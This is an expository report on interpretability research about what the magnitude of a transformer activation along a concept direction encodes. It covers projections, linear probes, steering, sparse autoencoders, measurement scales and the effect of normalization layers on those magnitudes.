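# What the size of an activation along a direction encodes in neural networks

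## Activations, directions and projections

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, called an activation, to the next. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, try to work out what these activations represent. Many of their results link a concept, such as positive sentiment, truthfulness or the year of an event, to a direction in the space of activations. Measuring an activation along a direction gives a number, such as 0.3, 3 or 30. What the size of that number means is a separate question from what the direction represents.

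### The residual stream

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the kind of network behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) for each one. Each layer then changes the vector at every token position. The vector at a particular layer and token position is called an *activation vector*. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, and one can picture it as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

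Layers change the vector by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the *residual stream*: the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. A transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. It computes how much weight each token should give to the others, mixes material from their vectors in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream. The second part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position alone. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list, typically four times as long, passes each entry through a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. With h for the residual stream and ℓ for the layer, Barez, Wu and colleagues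 (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the two steps as

h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Because each layer adds its output to the vector, contributions along a direction accumulate. If two layers each add 2 units along the same direction, those 4 units remain until a later layer adds a negative amount. Real transformers also rescale the vector before each part takes its input, a step the equations omit, and this complicates any claim about size.

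Individual entries of the residual stream have no special significance. Rotating the whole space, and the matrices to match, would change the entries but leave the network's behavior identical. This is one reason researchers look for meaningful directions instead of trying to interpret single entries.

### Measuring along a direction

A *direction* here is a vector of length one that a researcher takes to stand for a concept. The *norm* of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The *projection* of an activation onto a direction is their dot product, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries.

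In two dimensions, the activation a = (7, 1) has a projection of 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5 onto the unit direction d = (0.6, 0.8). The part of a that lies along d is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Subtracting it from a leaves (4, −3), which is orthogonal to d. Any activation can be split this way into a part along a direction and a part orthogonal to it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) treats the size of the part along the direction as a continuous measure of how strongly the feature is present. The projection also equals the norm of a, √50 or about 7.07, times the cosine of the angle between a and d. A projection can therefore be large because the activation is long or because it points in nearly the same direction as d.

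The projection of (7, 1) onto d can double from 5 to 10 in more than one way. Multiplying the whole activation by two gives (14, 2), which has a norm of 14.1. Adding another five units of d gives (10, 5), which has a norm of 11.2. This doubles only the part along d and leaves the remainder at (4, −3). The projection is 10 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them on its own. A projection can also be negative or zero. The projection of (−7, −1) is −5, and that of (4, −3) is zero even though its norm is 5.

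Giving d unit length is a convention, but it matters because a direction ten times as long would make every dot product ten times as large. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that researchers often switch conventions within one study. Their example is well-known work by Arditi and colleagues on the direction behind a chat model's refusals. In one intervention, Arditi and colleagues added the vector to activations at its original length. In another, they rescaled it to length one before removing its component from the activations. The vector's original length affects the result of the first intervention but not the second.

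A common way to find a direction, described in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026), is to run the model on inputs that show a concept and on inputs that do not, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other. Projecting a new input's activation onto this direction gives the input a score, and a higher score is taken to mean that it shows more of the concept. That interpretation is an extra assumption, because the method only compares inputs with and without the concept and does not define what a projection twice as large would mean.

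### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts are directions is older than transformers. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that in a language model's word vectors, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if adding a fixed vector changed a word's gender. The pattern is inconsistent, however. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) notes that one popular set of word vectors reached 75% accuracy on such analogies but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark.

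Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the hypothesis its modern form. They call a property of the input that a network represents a *feature*. Feature number i has a direction Wᵢ and, on a given input, a value xᵢ, and the activation is the weighted sum

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

The x's are the sizes this report is about. The activation is a linear function of the feature values, though the features can be complicated functions of the text. One argument for expecting this format is that a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a dot product, so it can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step.

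Versions of the formula differ in which values they allow for the coefficients. Barez and colleagues allow any real number. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) allows only zero or positive values, with at most a fixed number of them nonzero on any input. If feature values cannot be negative, something in the activation other than the feature must account for a projection of −5.

The strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all features that networks use, looks false. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weak version, which covers only some features, is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues propose that every claim should specify its model, layer, feature and dataset. This seems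 right, and claims about size should specify them too.

In July 2024 Chris Olah, a co-author of the toy models paper, revised the definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The old wording, Olah wrote, had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah kept only the second claim. Linearity now means two things. *Composition as addition* means that a network represents several features at once by adding their vectors. *Intensity as scaling* means that scaling a feature's vector changes the feature's intensity but not its content. A circle of weekdays can meet both conditions. Each day is a point on the circle, and moving outward along the ray from zero through that point gives the same day at a higher intensity, while moving to a different day changes the angle. (A constant offset may shift the zero point.)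 Olah also considered requiring that a linear function be able to recover the intensity, up to some noise, but left that open and expressed little confidence that any of these definitions would last.

This account thus includes scaling in the meaning of "linear", but it does not define intensity. The word has an everyday sense for anger or praise, but it is harder to say what a more intense Tuesday would be, and 1900 is not a more intense 1800. Braun similarly cautions that magnitude may mean something different for categories such as languages or animals than for sentiment and physical size, which have a natural order and should scale smoothly along their directions.

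### More features than dimensions

A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually orthogonal directions, but a language model presumably has to represent far more than a few thousand properties of text. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all orthogonal.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. They generated lists of feature values and trained a network to compress each list x into a shorter vector h = Wx, then reconstruct the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a learned offset. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network stored only the two most important features, each on its own axis. When each feature was zero 80% of the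 time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

Features whose directions are not orthogonal cause *interference*. Neighboring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one feature has the value 1 and the other four are absent, the projections onto its two neighbors are still about 0.31, and those onto the remaining two are about −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative projections, and a negative offset can remove small positive ones. But from a projection of 0.31 alone, one cannot tell whether that feature is weakly present or a neighbor is fully present. Interference can be smaller in high-dimensional spaces, because the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number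 of stored features can still grow exponentially even when the next layer has to retrieve them linearly.

Elhage and colleagues gave the features in their toy models graded values and trained the networks to reproduce those values, so activation size represents the amount of a feature by design. Whether language models store graded amounts is still an open question, as is whether superposition occurs in models of that scale. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, because neurons can respond to several unrelated concepts without it.

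### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

According to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), "linear" refers to three related observations: simple linear classifiers can recover concepts from activations, adding a vector to the activations changes what a model writes, and activations are sums of feature directions.

A *linear probe* is a small model fitted to predict something about an input from its activation vector. It multiplies each entry by a weight, then adds the results and a constant. For a yes-or-no label, the probe is usually a logistic regression, which turns the sum into a probability. For a number such as a year, it is often a *ridge regression*, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty keeps the probe from fitting noise when the vectors have thousands of entries, but it also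 tends to pull predictions toward the average. *R²* measures how well the probe predicts a number. It is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe no better than guessing the average scores 0, and scores on new data can be negative.

A linear probe's accuracy can depend heavily on what it has to predict. Lee and colleagues cite a model that Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023, trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes reached 62 to 75% accuracy when predicting whether a square held a black or a white piece, and 99% when predicting whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent. Even 99% accuracy shows only that the information is present in linear form. Determining whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

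*Steering* is such an intervention. A researcher adds a multiple α of a direction to the activations at some layer while the model runs, and observes how the output changes. If the direction is a unit vector, this raises the projection at that point by exactly α. Doubling α may not double the effect on behavior, so the effect has to be measured. A probe's weights have the same number of entries as a steering vector, but they don't necessarily make a good one. Yao and colleagues show that the two transform differently when the coordinates change. Stretching one axis to twice its length doubles the steering vector's entry on that axis, while the probe's weight has to halve to give the same reading.

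A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns directions without a predefined list of concepts. It is trained to convert each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then to rebuild the vector from that list. Each entry is the activation size of one *latent*, an item in a learned dictionary with its own direction. Training minimizes the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total size of the entries. Developers usually hold the dictionary directions at length one. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking all the entries and lengthening the directions to match, which would make the sizes arbitrary.

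Comparing the numbers that all these tools produce can mislead. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports on a direction in a language model that tracks well enough whether the gains or losses in a prompt are already realized or exist only on paper. But the size of a prompt's projection onto that direction was almost no help in predicting the wager once other differences between prompts were taken into account. Across all prompts, a projection one standard deviation larger went with a wager about 84 Swiss francs higher. Controlling for the subject of the prompt, the amounts involved and similar factors shrank the difference to about 5 francs, which was no longer statistically significant. Within matched pairs of prompts, the correlation between the change in projection and the change in wager was 0.07.

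Suppose one sentence has a projection of 5 on a direction for positive sentiment and another has a projection of 10. The second sentence might be twice as positive, or the model might assign a higher probability to its being positive. Or both sentences might count as positive, and the difference might not encode anything. On a direction for dates, the same difference might represent a number of years.

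## Four things the size of a projection can mean

Each of these possibilities ties the projection p to a different variable, and the linear representation hypothesis does not specify which one is correct. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) describes the coefficient of a feature as its weight, "or sometimes just presence or absence". A definite claim about size must specify a function from some state of the world, or of the model, to p.

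### The four readings

Under the *presence reading*, the projection p equals a fixed value b when the concept applies and 0 when it does not. Under the *confidence reading*, p = g(P), where P is the probability the model gives to the concept applying and g is an increasing function. Under the *intensity reading*, p = f(s), where s is the degree to which the concept applies and f is an increasing function with f(0) = 0. Under the *scalar reading*, p = mv + c, where v is a quantity in the world, such as a year or a latitude, and m and c are constants. In a weaker version of the scalar reading, p can be any increasing function of v.

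A theorem supports the presence reading. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) define the direction for a concept such as "animal" by its effect on the model's predictions. Adding it to the activation after the last layer must raise the probability that the next word is about an animal, without changing the relative probabilities of different animals. Any positive multiple of the direction meets this definition, so the definition does not set a magnitude. The model scores each possible next word with a vector, and the definition requires every animal word's vector to have the same projection b onto the direction. If "dog" had a larger projection than "cat", pushing the activation toward "animal" would also make "dog" more likely relative to "cat". The vectors of all other words must also share a single projection,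 which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero.

Park and colleagues expected real models to match this only roughly. In Google's Gemma-2B, they fitted directions for 593 categories of nouns, using 70% of each category's words, and scaled each direction so that the predicted projection was 1. The held-out words had projections near 1 on average, and random words had projections near 0. Only the held-out words are good evidence, because the fitting method favors directions along which a category's words vary little. The same paper reports that related concepts have orthogonal directions, but *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* objects that this orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. This is a reason to be wary of the method, although the objection does not directly concern the result on sizes.

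Also, the equality holds for word vectors but not for activations. Adding α units of the direction to an activation raises the score of every animal word by αb, which multiplies the odds of an animal word against any non-animal word by e^(αb). So the projection of an activation behaves like confidence about the next word, while the projection of a word's vector along the same direction marks presence.

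*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) claims that the sign of an activation's entry encodes content and its magnitude encodes confidence. Replacing every entry of the last activation vector with +1 or −1, according to its sign, preserved 56 to 94% of top-five next-token accuracy across four models. Using only the 800 largest entries worked at least as well as using all of them. These results are good evidence that signs carry much of the content and that large entries matter more. They are weaker evidence about confidence, because an entry can matter more without tracking any probability, and single entries are not concept directions. In a 2025 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Jermyn and Gurnee mention low confidence as one possible cause of small feature activations, along with flaws in the learned dictionary.

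Tool builders often assume that the size of a projection measures intensity. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes an agent that scores activations along directions for concepts such as formality. The agent is instructed to read the sign of the score as the side of the concept and the magnitude as "how strongly". But for praise in a review, "how strongly" can mean how strong the praise is or how much of the review is praise. Anthropic encountered the second quantity when it had Claude rate, from 0 to 10, how relevant a feature's concept was to a piece of text. The concept was present in most places where the feature was active, but its relevance varied.

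Even a well-controlled experiment can fit several readings. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test that Anthropic describes, a user reports having taken some Tylenol, and the prompts differ only in the dose. As the dose rises to life-threatening levels, the activation along "afraid" grows and the activation along "calm" falls. This rules out a direction that responds only to frightening words. But a larger dose makes harm both more probable and more severe, and it is also a larger number, so the result fits the confidence, intensity and scalar readings.

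The scalar reading differs from the intensity reading in what a projection of zero means. Zero on a praise direction means there is no praise, but zero on a year direction need not correspond to any year. A sentence that mentions no year still has some projection onto the year direction, and the formula would convert that projection into a year.

### Four sentences about a film

Take a direction for praise and four sentences. Suppose the model gives a 98% probability that the first two are praise, 70% for the third and 2% for the fourth, and that the strengths of praise are 4, 9, 9 and 0 out of 10. Suppose also that the presence reading counts the concept as applying above 50%. With invented units, the projections would be:

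| Reading | "The film is good" | "The film is superb" | "The film is possibly superb" | "The film came out in 1994" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Confidence | 9.8 | 9.8 | 7 | 0.2 |
| Intensity | 4 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Probability times intensity | 3.9 | 8.8 | 6.3 | 0 |

Comparing "good" with "superb" shows whether strength matters when the model is sure of both. Comparing "good", which is mild but certain, with "possibly superb", which is extreme but uncertain, is more informative. The projection falls from 9.8 to 7 under the confidence reading and rises from 4 to 9 under the intensity reading. It also rises if the projection is the product of confidence and intensity, as in the last row, so this pair alone cannot establish a pure intensity reading. Comparing "superb" with "possibly superb" can separate the intensity and product readings, because the projection should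 fall only under the product reading.

The result also depends on which concept the direction stands for. Suppose it stands for "superb" rather than praise in general. The model might then give "good" perhaps a 5% probability of qualifying, and under the confidence reading the projections would be 0.5 for "good", 7 for "possibly superb" and 9.8 for "superb". This is the same order as in the last row of the table, so confidence about a strict concept can be mistaken for intensity on a looser one.

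Hedges make the projection harder to interpret. "Possibly" expresses the reviewer's doubt, and the model can be confident about that doubt. The direction might also respond to the word "possibly" itself. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) ruled out a similar confusion when extracting directions for a model's confidence in its own answers, by checking that none of the answers contained words such as "maybe" or "perhaps". For film reviews, one could use ambiguous slang such as "The film was sick", which might express high praise or disgust and contains no hedge.

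Confidence may not be a single quantity either. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that activations predicted a model's stated confidence and its calibrated confidence largely independently, so researchers who read confidence from activations have to specify which of the two they mean.

The sentence about 1994 needs a different direction, one for release years. On a scalar reading, with one unit per decade counted from 1950, the projection is 4.4 for 1994 and 0.4 for 1954. On a presence reading, the direction marks only that the text states a release year, so the projection is the same for both. To separate the scalar reading from confidence, one can leave the year out and name two films from 1994, one famous and one obscure. Their projections should match if the direction encodes the year, and the obscure film's should be smaller if the direction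 encodes the model's confidence. Repeating the test with films from another decade makes it cleaner, because a model with low confidence in a year may represent something close to the average year, which would lower the projection for recent films and raise it for old ones.

### What kind of scale a projection supports

Psychologists faced the same problem with sensations. A British committee debated for seven years, without agreeing, whether anyone could measure a sensation such as loudness. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that measurement means assigning numerals by rules, and that different rules give different kinds of scale. The kinds differ in which changes to the numbers leave the scale as useful as before.

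The numbers on a *nominal* scale, such as those on football shirts, are only labels, so one can swap them freely. An *ordinal* scale, such as the hardness of minerals, allows any change that keeps the order. An *interval* scale allows only changes of the form x′ = ax + b, like those that convert Celsius to Fahrenheit or dates from one calendar to another. Equal differences mean the same thing anywhere on the scale, but ratios have no meaning, so the year 2000 is not twice the year 1000. A *ratio* scale, such as length or a count of eggs, allows only multiplication by a constant, and one value on it can be twice another.

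A projection is a length in activation space, so one can always double it. Stevens's test is whether the doubling corresponds to anything in the concept. The presence reading needs only a nominal scale with two labels. A scalar reading of years can reach at most an interval scale, while one of populations could reach a ratio scale. The intensity reading is harder to classify because it has a zero but doesn't fix the spacing between "good" and "superb". Unless someone measures praise independently, it gives only an order with a zero.

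This matters because researchers routinely average projections. Suppose two reviews from one magazine have projections of 0 and 9 on a praise direction, and two from another magazine both have 4. The first magazine's average is higher, at 4.5 against 4. Taking square roots preserves the order of the individual reviews but changes the averages to 1.5 and 2, so the second magazine's is now higher. If the direction supports only an ordinal scale, neither comparison is more correct than the other.

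Most scales in psychology were ordinal, and Stevens did not want to ban averaging on them because he accepted that it often led to fruitful results. Statisticians have objected to the whole scheme. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that people who use it to choose statistical methods ignore criticisms as old as the scheme. One weakness is that probabilities, which have a fixed zero and a fixed maximum, fit none of the four types well. For projections, the scheme is most useful for checking claims, such as the claim that one text is "twice as positive" as another, which requires a ratio scale.

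### Units and zeros

Suppose one layer writes a feature with value x along a vector d, and a later layer reads it by taking the dot product with a vector w. The later layer receives x(d·w). Making d ten times as long and w a tenth as long makes the projection ten times larger but leaves this product, and therefore the model's behavior, unchanged.

The argument extends to whole spaces. An activation (3, 2) and a word vector (4, 1) give the word a score of 3 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 14. If we stretch the activation's first axis tenfold and shrink the word vector's first axis tenfold, the score is still 30 × 0.4 + 2 × 1 = 14. Park and colleagues use the general form of this change, transforming the activations with one invertible matrix and the word vectors with the matrix that compensates for it, so every next-word probability stays the same. Normalization limits which of these changes are possible inside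 a transformer. Still, we cannot determine from the model's behavior whether a feature's true size is 3 or 30, so the unit is a convention.

Changing the unit preserves the ratio between two projections, but moving the zero changes it. Projections of 5 and 10 can be rescaled to 50 and 100, and the second is still twice the first. Subtracting 4 from the original values gives 1 and 6, so the second is now six times the first. Like a change of unit, this shift need not affect the model's output, because a layer that reads the feature can add the 4 back through its own offset. Park and colleagues' origin is also arbitrary, because subtracting the same vector from every word vector changes all scores by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. A researcher who says that one projection is twice another therefore has to justify the zero, for instance by showing that inputs without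 the concept cluster tightly around it.

*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) defines its unit and zero explicitly. It subtracts the average activation over a set of reference prompts, projects the result onto a direction, and divides by the standard deviation of the reference prompts' projections. A score of 2 is therefore two standard deviations above the reference average, which doesn't imply twice as much of whatever the direction encodes as a score of 1. The zero depends on the reference set. If the reference prompts were all rave reviews, an average rave review would score 0.

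Even with a fixed unit, the projection a researcher computes may differ from the quantity a later layer reads. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows that the vectors that represent and retrieve a feature can be almost orthogonal. For example, suppose d = (1, 0) represents a feature and w = (1, 100) retrieves it. These vectors are more than 89 degrees apart. An activation of (3, 0) has a projection of 3 onto d, and the later layer also reads 3. An activation of (3, 0.03) has the same projection, but the later layer reads 6. The paper also proves that the representing and retrieving vectors cannot be almost orthogonal when both have lengths close to one.

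### Decodable information and used information

A probe can recover information that the model never uses. A probe with thousands of weights can also reach high accuracy by memorizing which words go with which label, so some of its accuracy may not come from the concept. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard remedies. *Control tasks* assign random labels to words, and a probe that learns these nearly as well as the real labels is mostly memorizing. To test whether the model uses the information, Elazar and colleagues removed the direction a probe had found and measured how much the model's performance changed.

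A probe can read a value from activations that don't affect the network's answer, and activations can affect the answer even where a probe reads the value less accurately. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, which handles patches of an image the way a language model handles tokens, to count up to ten objects. They then copied activation vectors from one image's run into another's. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total count from a single object's patch with over 90% accuracy, yet copying that patch's vector had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did worse, but copying one object's vector from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The change was often the wrong size, though. A vector from a three-object image raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never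 to 3, so these middle-layer vectors affect the count without carrying an accurate value of it.

The same split appears with single projections. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied an axis between vision and language in Chameleon-7B, an image and text model. A probe given only the projection onto this axis was perfectly accurate at layer 5, where intervening along the axis also had its largest effect. But the probe was informative from the input up to layer 15, so its accuracy did not identify the layer where intervention had the most effect. In part of another model, BAGEL, information was decodable at some layers while interventions along a single direction had no effect.

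A probe's weights can also mislead about which of its components affect the model's answers, partly because they ignore activation size. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into the latents of a sparse autoencoder. The model had been prompted to answer factual questions deceptively. Removing latents that ranked high both for the probe and for the model's own sensitivity flipped its true-or-false answer in 13 to 27% of cases. Removing the same number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Yet the probe-only latents shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as the shared ones. Latents chosen for their alignment with the probe flipped 6.1% of answers, compared with 17.6% for latents chosen by a ranking that took activation size into account.

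Wattenberg and Viégas offer a possible mechanism for such gaps. If a layer multiplies information from the previous token by a matrix A and copies the result into the current token, toxicity has two directions, v for the current token and Av for the previous one. A probe fitted at a harmless final word would find only Av, but the best intervention might have to subtract different amounts of both, so the size of the probe's reading would be a poor guide to how much to subtract.

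### Evidence for each reading

The readings make different demands on order, spacing, new values and interventions:

| Reading | Order | Spacing | Values not used in fitting | Effect of adding the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | No order among positive cases | Two tight clusters | New examples join the right cluster | The concept appears, and adding more changes little |
| Confidence | Rises with the model's probability at fixed strength | Follows a stated function of probability | Holds for new sources of doubt | Doubt shrinks, but "good" stays "good" |
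| Intensity | Rises with degree at fixed certainty | Matches independent ratings | Places degrees between and beyond those used | "Good" becomes "superb" |
| Scalar | Rises with the quantity | Equal differences give equal steps | Extends to years outside the fitted range | The answer moves by the predicted amount |

The column on new values matters most for directions computed as the difference between two groups' averages, such as those for validity and plausibility in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025). That method doesn't constrain where half-plausible arguments fall, so if they fall between the two groups, in order of plausibility, that is evidence for a graded reading.

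Evidence of order is much easier to get than evidence of spacing. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, define a *monotonic representation* as one in which entities with larger values lie further along a direction, which makes it an ordinal scale in Stevens's terms. They found candidate directions for birth years in Llama 2 13B and pushed activations along them while asking the model when Karl Popper was born. Without a push, the model correctly answers 1902. Increasingly large pushes along the best of these directions changed the answer to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and then 2012. The rank correlation between the pushes and the years was 0.98.

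The answers changed in very uneven steps. Moving from 70 to 80% of the largest push changed the answer by 44 years, while the full range of pushes in the other direction took it back only to 1880. For the population of the German town of Zittau, the answers jumped from 40,000 to figures in the billions. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that common numbers in the training data and the way the model splits numbers into tokens cause some of the jumps. If so, the stored values might be more evenly spaced than the answers, but the experiment cannot show whether they are. The direction that best predicted the model's answers also wasn't the one that changed them most smoothly. Along that direction, one range of negative pushes gave 1619, and a stronger push gave 1888.

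An intervention on one quantity should also leave others unchanged. In Llama 2 13B, pushes along birth-year directions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the stated birth year and 0.68 with the stated death year. Some of that overlap is reasonable, since people born later usually die later. But in the smaller Llama 2 7B, pushes affected untargeted properties almost as much as targeted ones, with average correlations of 0.53 for untargeted properties and 0.65 for targeted ones. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model's directions may partly encode a general range from small to large numbers, which the model turns into a year, a height or a population depending on the question.

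## What normalization layers do to size

Transformers rescale the activation vector before each attention or MLP step. The rescaling depends on the whole vector, so the same projection of 5 in the residual stream can be large or small by the time it reaches the next step.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Language models mostly use one of two formulas. Ba, Kiros and Hinton proposed the older one in *Layer Normalization* (2016). For an activation vector h with n entries,

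LayerNorm(h) = γ ⊙ (h − μ) / σ + β

where μ is the average of the entries and σ = √((1/n) Σ(hᵢ − μ)² + ε) is their standard deviation. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Training sets the *gains* γ and the offsets β, which are the same for every input, and ε is a tiny constant such as 10⁻⁶ that prevents division by zero. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) gives the geometry. Subtracting μ removes the part of h that lies along the vector (1, 1, …, 1), and dividing by σ gives the remainder a length of √n.

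Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the subtraction:

RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ h / r, where r = √(‖h‖²/n + ε)

and ‖h‖ is the norm of h. They suspected that the rescaling did the useful work, and their models matched the quality of LayerNorm models with 7 to 64% less running time. The subtraction does seem to matter little. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) found that LayerNorm models produce vectors almost orthogonal to (1, 1, …, 1) anyway. The calculations below use RMSNorm because it is simpler.

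The original transformer normalized the residual stream itself, after each addition. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, showed that this *post-norm* layout produces large gradients near the output at the start of training, which makes training unstable unless it begins with very small steps. The *pre-norm* layout normalizes only the copy of the stream that each step receives:

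h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) calls pre-norm the current standard. In a pre-norm model, the residual stream keeps its raw length, so activations recorded from it have their raw sizes. Every component that reads from the stream receives a normalized copy. The final normalization comes after the last layer, just before the model computes its vocabulary scores.

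### Scaling the whole vector and scaling one part

Ignoring ε, multiplying h by a positive constant c does not change the normalization layer's output. The norm of ch is c‖h‖, so r becomes cr, and γ ⊙ ch/(cr) = γ ⊙ h/r. In LayerNorm, μ and σ are both multiplied by c, which cancels in the same way. With ε included, c does not cancel exactly. *Power law graph attention* (2026) proves that scaling the input by c has the same effect as dividing ε by c². If the entries are around 1 in size and ε is 10⁻⁶, making the vector ten times as long changes the output by less than one part in a million.

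LayerNorm and RMSNorm compute their divisor from each vector alone, which removes the vector's length completely. But batch normalization, an older method, uses averages over many examples, so an example with unusually large activations still has large ones afterwards.

Changing one part of the vector relative to the rest does change the output. If two vectors h₁ and h₂ have the same RMSNorm output and no gain is zero, then h₁/r₁ = h₂/r₂, so h₂ is a positive multiple of h₁. But if only the part of a vector along some direction changes, and the remainder is nonzero, the new vector is not a multiple of the old one, so its output differs.

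The earlier example of (7, 1), projected onto (0.6, 0.8), shows both cases. With all gains set to 1:

| Vector | Raw projection | r | After RMSNorm | Normalized projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 1) | 5 | 5 | (1.4, 0.2) | 1.00 |
| (14, 2), the whole vector doubled | 10 | 10 | (1.4, 0.2) | 1.00 |
| (10, 5), five units added along the direction | 10 | 7.9 | (1.26, 0.63) | 1.26 |

The last two vectors have the same raw projection, but normalization gives them different projections in the next layer's input. Doubling the whole vector leaves that input unchanged, while doubling only the part along the direction raises the projection by 26%.

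Normalization partly settles the earlier question about units by making the relative sizes of features at one layer real properties of the model. Smaller reading weights can no longer fully compensate for a longer feature vector, because the longer vector lengthens the whole activation and so shrinks the normalized projections onto every other direction. The features' common unit is still arbitrary. Multiplying the token vectors and the output of every attention and MLP step by ten makes all raw projections ten times as large but leaves all normalized vectors and predictions unchanged, so a raw projection can be interpreted only relative to the length of the activation it came from.

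### A direction's share of the vector

Write the activation as h = a·v + r⊥, where v is a unit direction, a is the projection onto it, and r⊥ is the remainder, orthogonal to v and of length R. The norm of h is √(a² + R²). With all gains at 1, RMSNorm multiplies h by √n/‖h‖, so the projection after normalization is

√n · a / √(a² + R²)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between h and v, and it always lies between −1 and 1. The factor √n is the same for every input. (In a model with 4,096 entries per vector it is 64.) For a remainder of length R = 100, the formula gives:

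| Raw projection a | Normalized projection, without the √n | Factor that multiplies the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1000 | 0.995 | 0.10 |

When a is small compared with R, the normalized value grows almost in proportion to a, so doubling a from 10 to 20 nearly doubles it. At larger a the curve flattens, and raising a from 200 to 1000 adds only 11% to the normalized value. Steering a model by increasing a therefore has less and less effect as the normalized value nears its limit. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) accordingly treats changes of angle and changes of norm as separate interventions.

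Once a direction dominates the vector, making it larger barely changes its own normalized value but shrinks everything else (last column). At a = 1000, every feature in the remainder reaches the next layer at a tenth of its former strength. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) argues that an entry of the residual stream can grow very large "without much altering what the next block computes". This is true when the whole vector grows, but when a single entry grows, it is true only if the next block makes little use of the features that shrink as a result.

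Suppose a direction encodes years on an even scale, so that each century adds 20 units to a. Starting from zero with R = 100, three successive centuries bring the normalized value to 0.196, 0.371 and 0.514. Normalization has turned equal steps into unequal ones of 0.196, 0.175 and 0.143. The values stay in order here because R is constant, but the order can change when R varies. If one sentence has a = 20 and R = 100 and another has a = 30 and R = 200, their normalized values are 0.20 and 0.15, so the sentence with the larger a has the smaller normalized value. Similarly, the same amount of praise along a praise direction reaches later layers as a weaker signal when the rest of the vector is larger.

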